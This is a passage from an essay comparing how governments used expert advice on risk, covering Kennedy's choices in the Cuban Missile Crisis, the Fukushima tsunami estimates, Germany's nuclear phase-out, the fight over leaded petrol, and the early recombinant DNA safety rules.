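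Kennedy recorded his meeting with them later that morning, and *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes the transcript. He feared that if he bombed Cuba, the Soviets would seize West Berlin, which the West could not defend with conventional forces, leaving him no response except nuclear weapons. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, expected no reprisal if the United States stood firm. He predicted that a blockade would lead "right into war" and called it almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. LeMay's expertise was in bombing and did not extend to predicting Soviet behavior.

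The chiefs' expertise did matter in judging what an air strike could achieve. At the meeting of the National Security Council (1962) the next day, intelligence officers said that 16 missiles could be launched within about 18 hours of an order. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. On October 21 the general who would command the attack told Kennedy he expected to miss 5 to 10 percent. About five of the 16 might survive by McNamara's estimate, and one or perhaps two by the general's. Each missile could carry a warhead more than 60 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

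McNamara argued for the blockade but listed its disadvantages, including that it would be slow and might make the United States look weak. Taylor warned that the Soviets would use the time to hide the missiles, and Kennedy accepted that more of them would become operational. But if he started with the blockade, he could still bomb Cuba afterward, whereas he could not take back an air strike that had killed thousands of Russians. The intelligence agencies also predicted that Soviet ships would not try to force their way through. Kennedy therefore overrode the chiefs but still relied on expert advice, from officials who knew more about the Soviet Union.

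Kennedy announced the blockade on October 22, and the Soviet ships carrying more missiles turned back. The missiles already in Cuba remained, as the chiefs had warned. On October 26 Khrushchev offered to withdraw them if the United States promised not to invade. The next day he also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to answer only the first offer, and the chiefs formally proposed air strikes followed by an invasion. Kennedy kept returning to the trade, because the Jupiters were obsolete and he wanted Khrushchev to have something to show for backing down. That evening he sent his brother to promise the Soviet ambassador privately that the United States would remove the Jupiters within months. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles on October 28.

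### What nobody in Washington knew

McNamara had told the council that 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, but there were almost 43,000. American officials also did not know that the Soviets had brought about 100 tactical nuclear warheads, for use on the battlefield and against ships. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that obtains and publishes government documents, lists 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and six bombs for aircraft. A Soviet general revealed that the warheads had been there at a conference in Havana in 1992, shocking McNamara and other Americans present.

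An invasion would therefore have met a force at least five times as large as expected and armed with nuclear weapons. Some of the cruise missiles were within range of the American naval base at Guantánamo. The Soviets might not have used the nuclear weapons. The defense ministry drafted an order letting commanders use tactical weapons if they lost contact with Moscow, but the minister never signed it, and on October 27 Moscow forbade any use without its permission. Soviet veterans disagreed about whether commanders had received such authority orally. But that same day officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 against Khrushchev's instructions, so his orders were not a reliable safeguard.

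Kennedy chose the blockade because he was thinking of Berlin, his allies and the missiles that a strike would miss. He did not foresee a nuclear battle on the beaches, so he deserves credit for a sound choice on the evidence he had, but not for recognizing that danger. Some of the reasoning behind the blockade was mistaken. Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis, and some officials hoped that a blockade would keep nuclear warheads out of Cuba, when many had been there since October 4. The blockade also created new dangers. American destroyers used small explosive charges to force up Soviet submarines without knowing that each carried a nuclear torpedo, and one exhausted captain briefly ordered his crew to prepare to fire.

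The chiefs deserve some blame even judged by what they could have known at the time. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the scholarship, calls the tactical warheads a "known unknown." Reconnaissance planes had photographed a short-range rocket launcher by October 25, and the next day the CIA's director told Kennedy that such weapons could carry nuclear warheads. Nobody followed this up before the settlement. Morgan thinks the chiefs wanted an invasion too much to look for reasons against it. But Kennedy had heard the same warning, and Morgan thinks he would have ordered an attack within days if Khrushchev had refused the deal. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, gave a different account in 1987, saying that Kennedy had arranged for the United Nations to propose the missile trade publicly if the private offer failed.

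### Doubts about the participants' accounts

Historians have good reason to be wary of such recollections. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how Kennedy and his aides hid the trade for a quarter of a century. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir *Thirteen Days* and later admitted cutting the passages that showed the Jupiters were part of the deal. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, acknowledged in 1988 that the few officials who knew of the deal had denied it everywhere.

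The memoir also made Robert Kennedy look more consistently cautious than he was. On October 19 he was on the team that favored an attack, according to official notes. The next day he told the council that this was the last chance to destroy Castro and the missiles, though he then supported a blockade first, with an air strike if it failed.

Janis presented the crisis as a model of good group decision-making in 1972, when the main sources were insiders' memoirs and interviews. Recordings that became available later support part of his account, since Kennedy heard strong arguments against the blockade and asked the chiefs what the Soviets would do. But the sociologist David Gibson studied the recordings and found that the advisers stopped discussing some risks to reach agreement, and that the debate shifted toward the option Kennedy was known to prefer. Later researchers have also questioned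 whether groupthink explains the Bay of Pigs.

Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had urged Kennedy early on to offer to remove the Jupiter missiles. In December 1962 The Saturday Evening Post quoted an unnamed official who said that Stevenson had "wanted a Munich." According to the historian Gregg Herken, the official was Kennedy, who had written the line into a draft of the article.

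## Nuclear power: Fukushima and Germany's exit

Truman and Kennedy had to guess what an enemy would do with nuclear weapons. Regulators of nuclear power plants must judge how likely a reactor is to release radioactive material, a more technical question on which they rely mostly on engineers. Japan's regulators accepted a method of estimating tsunamis from a committee that included power company staff, and in March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Within months Germany decided to close all its reactors, although its reactor experts had found them better protected than Fukushima Daiichi's.

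### Two expert estimates in 2002

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built four of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors (numbers 1 to 4) on ground 10 meters above sea level and originally planned for a tsunami of 3.1 meters. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the cooling system still needs electricity. Most of the plant's backup power equipment was in basements or on ground floors, where one flood could disable it all.

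In February 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. Engineers took the past tsunami that had hit a site hardest, modeled the earthquake that best explained it, and varied the details to find the worst wave. The committee assumed no earthquake in the deep-sea trench off Fukushima, where none of the relevant kind was on record. Using this method, TEPCO increased its tsunami estimate to between 5.4 and 5.7 meters. It then raised pumps and made parts of buildings watertight, according to its *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*.

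Five months later, seismologists working for the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion reached a different conclusion. They counted three large "tsunami earthquakes" in the trench since 1600. Such earthquakes shake the land only mildly but raise very high waves. Because the trench has a similar structure along its length, the seismologists thought the next one could happen anywhere in it. Three in 400 years is one every 133 years, or about a 20 percent chance in any 30 years. The chance for the stretch off Fukushima alone was about 6 percent.

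The Tokyo High Court set out other experts' doubts in a 2025 judgment. Before publication, disaster officials in the Cabinet Office objected that three earthquakes were very little data and urged caution about spending heavily on that basis. In 2003 the Headquarters itself graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C, or "somewhat low," on a scale from A to D. In the civil engineers' 2004 survey of specialists, the seismologists on average gave a weight of 0.6 to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere in the trench and 0.4 to the view that it would not happen off Fukushima.

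Japan's regulator therefore had no consensus to defer to. In 2006 a study group found that a flood reaching one meter above ground level would cut a plant's power. TEPCO notes that the group examined only the effects of a flood, not its likelihood. The regulator then told the power companies verbally that they could use the civil engineers' method to assess tsunami safety.

### The 15.7-meter calculation

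New guidelines in 2006 required plants to withstand even an extremely rare tsunami, and the regulator ordered companies to recheck existing reactors. TEPCO asked an affiliate to calculate the tsunami that would follow if an earthquake like that of 1896, the best documented of the three, struck off Fukushima. In the spring of 2008 the affiliate reported a wave of up to 15.7 meters at the southeast edge of the site, with water about 2.6 meters deep beside the reactor 4 building.

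On June 10, 2008, TEPCO's civil engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. According to the Tokyo High Court, the number astonished everyone who had not already seen it. The engineers admitted that the government assessment gave no clear grounds for expecting such an earthquake off Fukushima, but said that science could not rule one out. They saw no way to leave the assessment out of TEPCO's safety check, because some of the specialists who would review the check had helped write the assessment. A wall would have to be about 10 meters high to keep the water off the site by itself.

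Muto asked for more information. That summer he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the assessment, and to build defenses only if the results showed they were needed. Asking for more research on a disputed claim was reasonable, but the society's method was the one the government's seismologists had contradicted, and TEPCO took no precautions while it waited.

In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, asked a regulatory panel why it had ignored new evidence about a huge tsunami that struck northeastern Japan in 869. TEPCO first gave the regulator its 15.7-meter tsunami estimate on March 7, 2011.

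Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, cut the plant's outside power. The tsunami flooded almost the entire area around reactors 1 to 4, up to 5.5 meters deep. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of reactors 1, 3 and 4. Japan has reported no deaths of residents from radiation exposure, but 44 hospital patients died in the evacuation, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, an article from the anti-nuclear group CNIC. More than 22,600 people were still living away from home in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

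### A captured regulator

In July 2012 an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident "profoundly manmade." It concluded that regulators had come to serve the power companies they oversaw, a problem known as regulatory capture. The nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it knew much less about the plants than their owners did. In 1993 another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all power, and then asked the companies to write the justification.

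The parliamentary commission also blamed TEPCO's management for a "distortion of risk management" (quoted in International House of Japan, 2026). In a 2014 report, the US National Academy of Sciences likewise counted the lack of a strong safety culture as an important cause.

In 2004 TEPCO's contractors gave the two expert views equal weight and put the yearly chance of a 10-meter wave at reactor 4 at slightly under 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 5,000 over 20 more years of operation. The accident will probably cost more than ¥20 trillion, so under the cost-loss rule, preventing it was worth about ¥4 billion, or roughly $40 million in 2008, even on TEPCO's own odds. A more independent regulator might have asked TEPCO to spend that much, which might have paid for watertight doors and a spare generator on the hill behind the plant, but not a large seawall.

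But those odds were low compared with the government assessment, which implied one such earthquake off Fukushima about every 530 years. Giving the assessment half weight makes that about once in 1,000 years. If one in five of those earthquakes sent water over the site, the chance of a flood over 20 years would be 1 in 250, and preventing it would be worth ¥80 billion. That would probably have paid for a wall. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and nobody in 2008 knew what the accident would cost, though Chernobyl had already shown that a major accident could cost a country a great deal.

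### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to require action, partly because the cases posed different legal questions.

In June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan (2022) ruled that the state did not owe evacuees compensation for failing to order protection. The majority did not decide whether the assessment was reliable. It reasoned that, if ordered to act, TEPCO would have built a wall designed for the 2008 estimate, mainly on the southeast side, and that the actual tsunami, which also came from the east, would have flooded the site anyway. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno agreed and added that before the accident experts did not regard watertight equipment as a reliable defense. Justice Mamoru Miura, the only dissenter, found the assessment a reasonable basis for action and thought that watertight doors and sealed openings could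 have protected the backup power much sooner than a wall. TEPCO's records partly support his view. The company had made some buildings more watertight after 2002, and a slide prepared for its top executives in February 2008 proposed sealing doors and pipe openings.

A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives, including Muto, to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion, nearly $100 billion, in a shareholder suit. The judges found the assessment scientifically reliable and wrote that the four "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety," according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling in June 2025, holding that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives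 over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

In the criminal case, the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) upheld the acquittals of Muto and another executive that March. It accepted that the assessment lacked strong supporting evidence, that its own publisher had rated it low, and that other agencies had not fully adopted it. The court concluded that the assessment had therefore not made the executives aware of a "realistic possibility" that a tsunami would cover the site. The judges applied this demanding test only to whether the executives had a duty to shut the plant down, because the prosecuting lawyers had not argued that a wall could have been finished in time.

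Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittal but wrote that TEPCO should have reported the 15.7-meter figure to the state promptly instead of waiting almost three years. An official order might then have followed, and the reactors would have had to stop at their next inspection, within 13 months, until the defenses were ready. Kusano wrote only that this might have prevented the disaster.

The judgments leave TEPCO's executives with no criminal conviction and no damages to pay, but they do not show that the regulator was right to rely on the civil engineers. The Supreme Court's majority in 2022 ruled on whether an order would have prevented the accident, not on whether the regulator should have issued one. Miura considered that question and concluded that it should have. The 2011 earthquake also released more than 20 times as much energy as the one in the assessment. The seismologists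 were right that a tsunami could flood the site, but they had not predicted an earthquake of that size.

### Germany's two commissions

A 2002 law would have closed Germany's last nuclear reactor in the early 2020s, but in late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Days after the Fukushima accident, Merkel, a physicist by training, suspended the extension and ordered the seven oldest reactors offline for three months. An eighth was already out of service.

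She then asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, the government's standing panel of nuclear engineers and other specialists, checked all 17 reactors against floods, earthquakes, power cuts and aircraft crashes. In May 2011 it reported that the reactors were better protected than Fukushima against floods and loss of power. It also found that some were more robust than others, and that the operators of several of the oldest could not show that their reactors would survive the crash of even a small aircraft.

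The other body was a new ethics commission of 17 people. It included clergy, social scientists, politicians and the head of a chemical company, but no reactor engineer. Some members held that a nuclear accident could do unlimited harm, so nobody should weigh it against ordinary benefits. Others were willing to compare risks. Both sides of the commission recommended closing every reactor within a decade, because they believed that less dangerous sources could replace nuclear power. Parliament agreed in June by 513 votes to 79. The last three reactors closed on April 15, 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany.

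Merkel did not dispute the engineers' findings. She told parliament that Fukushima had shown that even a country as technically advanced as Japan could not fully control the risks. Germany faces no comparable tsunami danger, but her argument did give some reason to doubt expert assurances, since Japan's experts had also said their plants were safe. Still, Merkel had no evidence that Germany's safety commission had been captured by the industry, and the commission had openly reported the weaknesses of the older plants.

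### The price of replacing the reactors

Economists have since tested the factual question of whether less dangerous sources would replace the reactors. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records of power plant operations after 2010 to train a machine-learning model. It predicted how much each plant would produce given conditions such as demand and the supply of wind and solar power. They then compared the model's predictions with and without the reactor closures, and estimated that most of the replacement power came from German coal plants and from other countries.

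To price the change, they added up the extra fuel and operating costs, the damage from carbon dioxide and the deaths from air pollution. For the deaths, they estimated how much dirtier the air became, applied published findings on how pollution raises mortality, and put a monetary value on each life. A 2019 draft estimated a cost of about $12 billion and about 1,100 additional deaths a year. The published version lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

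Defenders of the exit point out that German coal power has fallen by roughly half since 2010 while wind and solar power have grown enormously. Coal would have fallen faster, though, if the reactors had kept running. The defenders' case is stronger if the exit caused some of the growth in renewables by giving investors confidence and uniting political support behind wind and solar power. The economists' model takes wind and solar output as given, so it cannot show this effect, and nobody has measured it convincingly.

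Another reply is that the European Union caps carbon dioxide from power plants, so extra emissions in Germany leave fewer permits for plants elsewhere. This weakens the climate part of the estimate but not the larger part, the deaths from dirty air. The number of deaths is uncertain. Many people who die from air pollution are old or ill, so counting lost years of life instead of lives gives a lower cost. Critics also point out that the 2002 law would have closed the oldest reactors during the 2010s anyway, so some of the cost is due to that earlier decision.

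The most important reply is that closing reactors reduces the risk of an accident. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had operated for about 14,500 years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radioactive material, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 7,000 reactor-years. Eight or nine German reactors were closed for most of the period studied, so the low estimate of €3 billion a year comes to about €350 million per reactor. At the historical accident rate, the closures would be worthwhile only if an accident cost about €2.5 trillion, more than 15 times the cost of Fukushima at recent exchange rates. Some German estimates of the worst case are that high, because far more people live near German plants than near Fukushima. But such an accident would be rarer than one per 7,000 reactor-years, and the safety commission had found German reactors better protected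 than Fukushima's.

On these figures, the exit probably caused more deaths than it prevented. Someone who thinks no benefit can justify even a tiny risk of making a region uninhabitable can still support it. The ethics commission was entitled to make that value judgment, but the members who did not share it had relied on a prediction about the replacement power, and that prediction was largely wrong for the first years.

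### Where each government went wrong

In Japan, the regulator trusted experts with ties to the company whose costs depended on their answer, while seismologists without such ties had published a higher estimate. Officials could have noticed this in 2002 by comparing the two reports and their authors. TEPCO's own engineers took the higher estimate seriously in 2008, so a rule requiring companies to report such calculations at once would have given the regulator a second opinion from inside the industry.

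Merkel's mistake was to leave out some of the experts she needed. The safety commission knew about reactors and the ethics commission discussed which risks were acceptable, but neither specialized in air pollution. Before parliament voted, German researchers could have estimated how many people would die from burning more coal. The engineers had also found the oldest reactors weaker than the newest, so Germany could have closed the old ones and kept the rest running while it shut coal plants. Instead, it closed all its reactors, and a 2020 law allows the last coal plants to run until 2038.

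## Leaded petrol: when the industry held the expertise

Japan's regulator could have compared two tsunami estimates, one of them from seismologists with no ties to the power company. For about forty years, American officials judging leaded petrol had hardly any independent research to use, because the companies that sold the lead additive paid for most of the studies of its safety.

### The additive and the first deaths

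A petrol engine wastes less fuel if it squeezes the mixture of fuel and air harder before the spark lights it. With most fuels of the 1920s, this made the mixture burn far too fast, which caused a hammering noise called knock and could damage the engine. In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead, about one part in 1,300, stopped the knock. General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey began making it, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

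Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz's history of the dispute, reports that a division head at the service opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and recommended getting the data from industry. When Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who ran the service, asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental data.

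General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. In June 1924 General Motors obtained the right to comment on the bureau's manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, a new company that sold the additive, asked for the right to approve them as well, and the bureau agreed.

That October, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died within days, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. A supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane from overwork. At a DuPont plant, workers called one building "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. New York City and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that animals breathing diluted exhaust for eight months had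 shown no sign of lead poisoning.

### The conference of May 1925

Cumming had no legal power to ban the additive. On May 20, 1925, he brought company officials, scientists, doctors and trade unionists to Washington for a one-day conference, two weeks after Ethyl had suspended sales. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the arguments in detail.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, estimated how much lead the public would inhale from leaded petrol. He had measured about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000 parts of New York street air, so someone breathing 4,500 liters of that air in ten hours would take in 0.45 liters of carbon monoxide. He calculated that exhaust from leaded petrol would carry about 1.4 milligrams of lead with each liter of carbon monoxide, giving that person roughly half a milligram of lead a day. He cited an estimate that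 one milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning, and he expected garage workers to inhale several times as much lead as people on the street.

Henderson admitted that some of the lead would stay in the muffler. In the Bureau of Mines tests, only 28 percent of the lead had remained in the air, which would cut the street dose to under 0.2 milligrams. But he had compared the street dose with one that made adults visibly ill, and smaller doses might do harm that doctors would miss. He described hatters in Connecticut whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water, and whose doctors had not recognized mercury poisoning.

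Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, made a similar point. She said that lead accumulates slowly and seldom produces striking symptoms. A factory could supervise its workers, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She urged chemists to find a substitute.

Substitutes existed. Charles Kettering, Ethyl's president, told the conference that alcohol and certain petrols also allowed high compression without knock, though the most plentiful kind of petrol did not. The industry later claimed that it had no alternative, which Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* describes as false. But the alternatives had drawbacks. In the Bureau of Mines tests, many guinea pigs died after breathing high concentrations of benzol, a coal product that also prevented knock.

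Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make the world's oil last longer. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labor group, replied that it "was not a gift of God when those 11 men were killed," a figure that included deaths at all the plants. Most public health officials at the conference did not want a permanent ban. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said city health statistics gave no grounds for one.

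### Who had to prove what

Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired in 1924, made the argument that prevailed. He promised that if anyone showed an "actual hazard" to the public, Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol at once. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinions.

Kehoe's rule sounds reasonable, but it relied on somebody looking for the harm. Slow lead poisoning was easy to miss, the companies controlled most of the research money, and any uncertainty in a study counted in favor of continued sales. Burnham's opposite rule also had a weakness. He wanted sales to stop until someone had conclusively proved the additive safe, but nobody can prove that any substance is completely harmless. The cost-loss rule requires neither proof of harm nor proof of safety. Applying it would have meant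 estimating how likely the harm was, how many people it would reach, and how much more the other fuels would cost.

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts to study the question with public money. They compared 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Dayton and Cincinnati, some of whom had used leaded petrol for about two years. In January 1926, after seven months, they reported that there were at present "no good grounds" for prohibiting it. They also warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. That research never took place. Kehoe proposed that the industry pay for it instead, and sales resumed that June.

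### One laboratory's answers

Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, reports that the lead industry built Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati, paid all but one dollar of his yearly salary and financed most of his work. Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director. In a letter to his university's president, he described the laboratory as the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

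Kehoe found lead in people who did not work with it and concluded that a certain amount was normal. He believed that the body came to excrete as much lead as it took in, and that young children were safe from lead poisoning if their blood contained less than about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams. To answer critics who thought his comparison group in Dayton was contaminated, he tested villagers in rural Mexico and found lead in them too. But the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998).

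In 1959, when the manufacturers proposed raising the maximum dose of lead in petrol by a third, the U.S. Public Health Service asked a committee to assess the danger. Its members prepared by reading the official reports of 1925 and 1926, among other publications. By the early 1970s American refiners were adding more than 270,000 tons of lead to petrol each year.

### A geochemist's definition of normal

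Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), was an outsider to toxicology. While using lead isotopes to date the earth, he found that lead from the air, the water and his chemicals kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, where researchers wore gowns and masks. This let him measure amounts of lead that contamination had hidden in other laboratories, including Kehoe's.

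In 1965 Clair Patterson published an estimate of how much lead people would carry if nobody had ever mined it, based on the amounts that rocks, soil and water naturally release. He concluded that Americans carried as much as 100 times more. According to a table published by Caltech, a person would naturally absorb 1 microgram of lead a day from food, compared with 20 in modern conditions. The gap was far larger for air, which contained about 0.0005 micrograms per cubic meter in preindustrial times and more than 1 in modern cities. Kehoe's normal level was therefore only typical of a population that had already absorbed a great deal of industrial lead.

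This did not prove that the typical level was harmful, and Kehoe argued that people had adapted to it. Patterson replied that a poison's effects grow continuously with the dose, so the lack of obvious illness did not rule out damage. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publishing it, partly to expose its faults. He conceded that the issue could not be "swept under the rug."

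Patterson suffered professionally for his paper. He later told Herbert Needleman, a physician who studied lead and admired him, that people from Ethyl had visited him and offered research money for results that would help their cause. Afterward he lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him fired. Much of this account rests on his own recollection in a 1992 letter. It is better documented that the National Academy of Sciences left him out of its review of airborne lead in the early 1970s and appointed consultants from Ethyl, DuPont and Kehoe's laboratory.

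At a Senate hearing in 1966, Kehoe testified that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive." This may have been true, but almost all of that experience came from research the industry had paid for.

### Acting before the proof

In 1972 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed cutting lead in petrol to protect health. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, an insider's account, the proposal went against conventional wisdom and the agency struggled to find scientists to support it publicly. The EPA was overriding an apparent consensus that largely reflected one laboratory's work. Its final rules, issued in 1973, required refiners to reduce lead to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979.

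Ethyl and other companies sued, and in January 1975 a panel of judges struck the rules down because the EPA had not shown that lead from cars caused a "significant health hazard to a substantial portion of the general population," according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The panel's standard of proof was close to Kehoe's.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reversed that decision by five votes to four. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the majority reasoned that people can be in danger before anyone has been hurt. It wrote that regulation under such a law should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm." The EPA still had to show that the risk was significant, but the majority held that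 a smaller chance of a greater harm could count as danger, much as it would under the cost-loss rule.

Strong evidence of harm at ordinary levels came three years later. Needleman collected baby teeth from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston and measured their lead, which reflects several years of exposure. He compared 58 children with high levels to 100 with low levels. After allowing for factors such as parents' education, the high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests, and teachers who did not know the lead levels rated those children as more distractible. Critics, some of whom had worked with the lead industry, later accused him of misconduct. Investigators found errors but no misconduct, and studies in several countries have since linked low levels of lead to lower IQ.

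The United States phased out leaded petrol both to protect health and because lead ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers began fitting converters to most new cars for the 1975 model year, so those cars needed unleaded petrol. The EPA tightened the limit on lead to 0.1 grams per gallon in 1986, and the country banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

### What the lead did

Between 1976 and 1980, nearly 80 percent of American children aged six months to five years had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. American officials now investigate a child's exposure at 3.5, less than a twentieth of Kehoe's safety threshold for young children. *Diabetes and Exposure to Environmental Lead (Pb)* reports that children's average blood lead fell from 13.7 in 1976 to 3.2 in 1994. Manufacturers also stopped using lead solder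 in food cans during those years, but the decline in leaded petrol was probably the main cause, because average blood lead closely followed leaded petrol sales in the late 1970s.

In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each, and that more than 170 million of them had blood lead above 5 micrograms per deciliter in early childhood. For people born before national blood surveys began in 1976, they inferred childhood levels from how much leaded petrol the country was burning at the time. They then converted blood lead into lost IQ points using earlier studies of children.

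Both steps add uncertainty. Blood lead also came from paint, pipes and food, so petrol did not cause the whole loss. Children with more lead in their blood were often poorer, and researchers can only partly separate the effects of lead from those of poverty. An average loss of 2.6 points would be too small to notice in any one person, but if everyone lost that much, the share of people scoring below 70, a common cutoff for intellectual disability, would rise from about 2.3 to 3.4 percent.

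### What officials could have checked in 1925

Nobody in 1925 could have measured these losses, so Cumming lacked the proof to demand a ban. But he could have asked who had paid for the reassuring studies. The conference heard that a committee of three company representatives, including Kehoe, had coordinated the animal tests at the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University, which it called "impartial bodies." The results were therefore not independent of each other, and the contract that let Ethyl block the bureau's findings was in the government's own files. Henderson also told the conference that the companies had approached him in 1922 but dropped the matter after he insisted on working without dictation. When a company can veto publication, officials may see only the favorable findings. This is a risk wherever companies pay for research, as they do for much of the work on AI.

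The studies also needed repeating. Kehoe told the conference that his guinea pigs had about the same amount of lead in their bodies whether or not he had put leaded petrol on their skin, because dust from returned cans of the additive had contaminated the room. Both of his untreated monkeys had died, one of pneumonia and the other after escaping. He admitted that the guinea pig experiment was spoiled, but still thought it significant that none of the animals had clearly been poisoned.

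Kehoe and Frederick Flinn, who ran the Columbia tests, also disagreed at the conference about normal lead levels, forty years before Patterson's paper. Kehoe said that people with no known exposure excreted as much lead as laboratory staff who had handled the additive. Flinn objected that lead was not commonly found in healthy people. Two or three independent laboratories could have examined the same samples, as well as samples from people who lived far from industry.

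Cumming said his service had no money for such research. Ethyl had sold about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol by then, so a charge of a hundredth of a cent per gallon would have raised $30,000, enough to employ several scientists for a year. Even Flinn, whose study Ethyl had commissioned, wrote privately to the official in charge of the Bureau of Mines tests that he was convinced there was some hazard and that "unprejudiced persons" should study it.

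## Genetic engineering: the scientists' own rules, a citizens' panel and Europe's limits on crops

The molecular biologists who developed genetic engineering in the early 1970s stopped some of their own experiments before anyone got hurt, whereas the makers of leaded petrol kept selling it until others proved it harmful. Most governments accepted the safety rules the biologists wrote. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents to check those rules, and European governments later restricted genetically modified crops that most scientists considered safe.

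### A pause before any accident

By 1973 researchers could cut a gene out of one organism, splice it into a small ring of DNA and put the ring into bacteria, which copied it each time they divided. The spliced molecule is called recombinant DNA, and bacteria altered this way now make insulin for people with diabetes. The usual host was *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some researchers worried about giving it a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from a tumor-causing virus.

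Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already put off some of his own work because he could not be sure his staff were safe. Many newcomers to the field were biochemists who treated viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's safety habits, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments until an international conference could assess them. The letter had no legal force, but Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the pause.

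About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They had almost no data on the risks of recombinant DNA. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and wanted no restrictions, interrupted to say that nobody could even measure the risks. Most of the others thought the lack of data was a reason for caution. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out their agreement to match precautions to the estimated risk, starting with strict ones and adjusting them as evidence came in.

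The scientists defined four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered before leaving and filtered or burned the exhaust air. The scientists also agreed not to do some experiments for the time being, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

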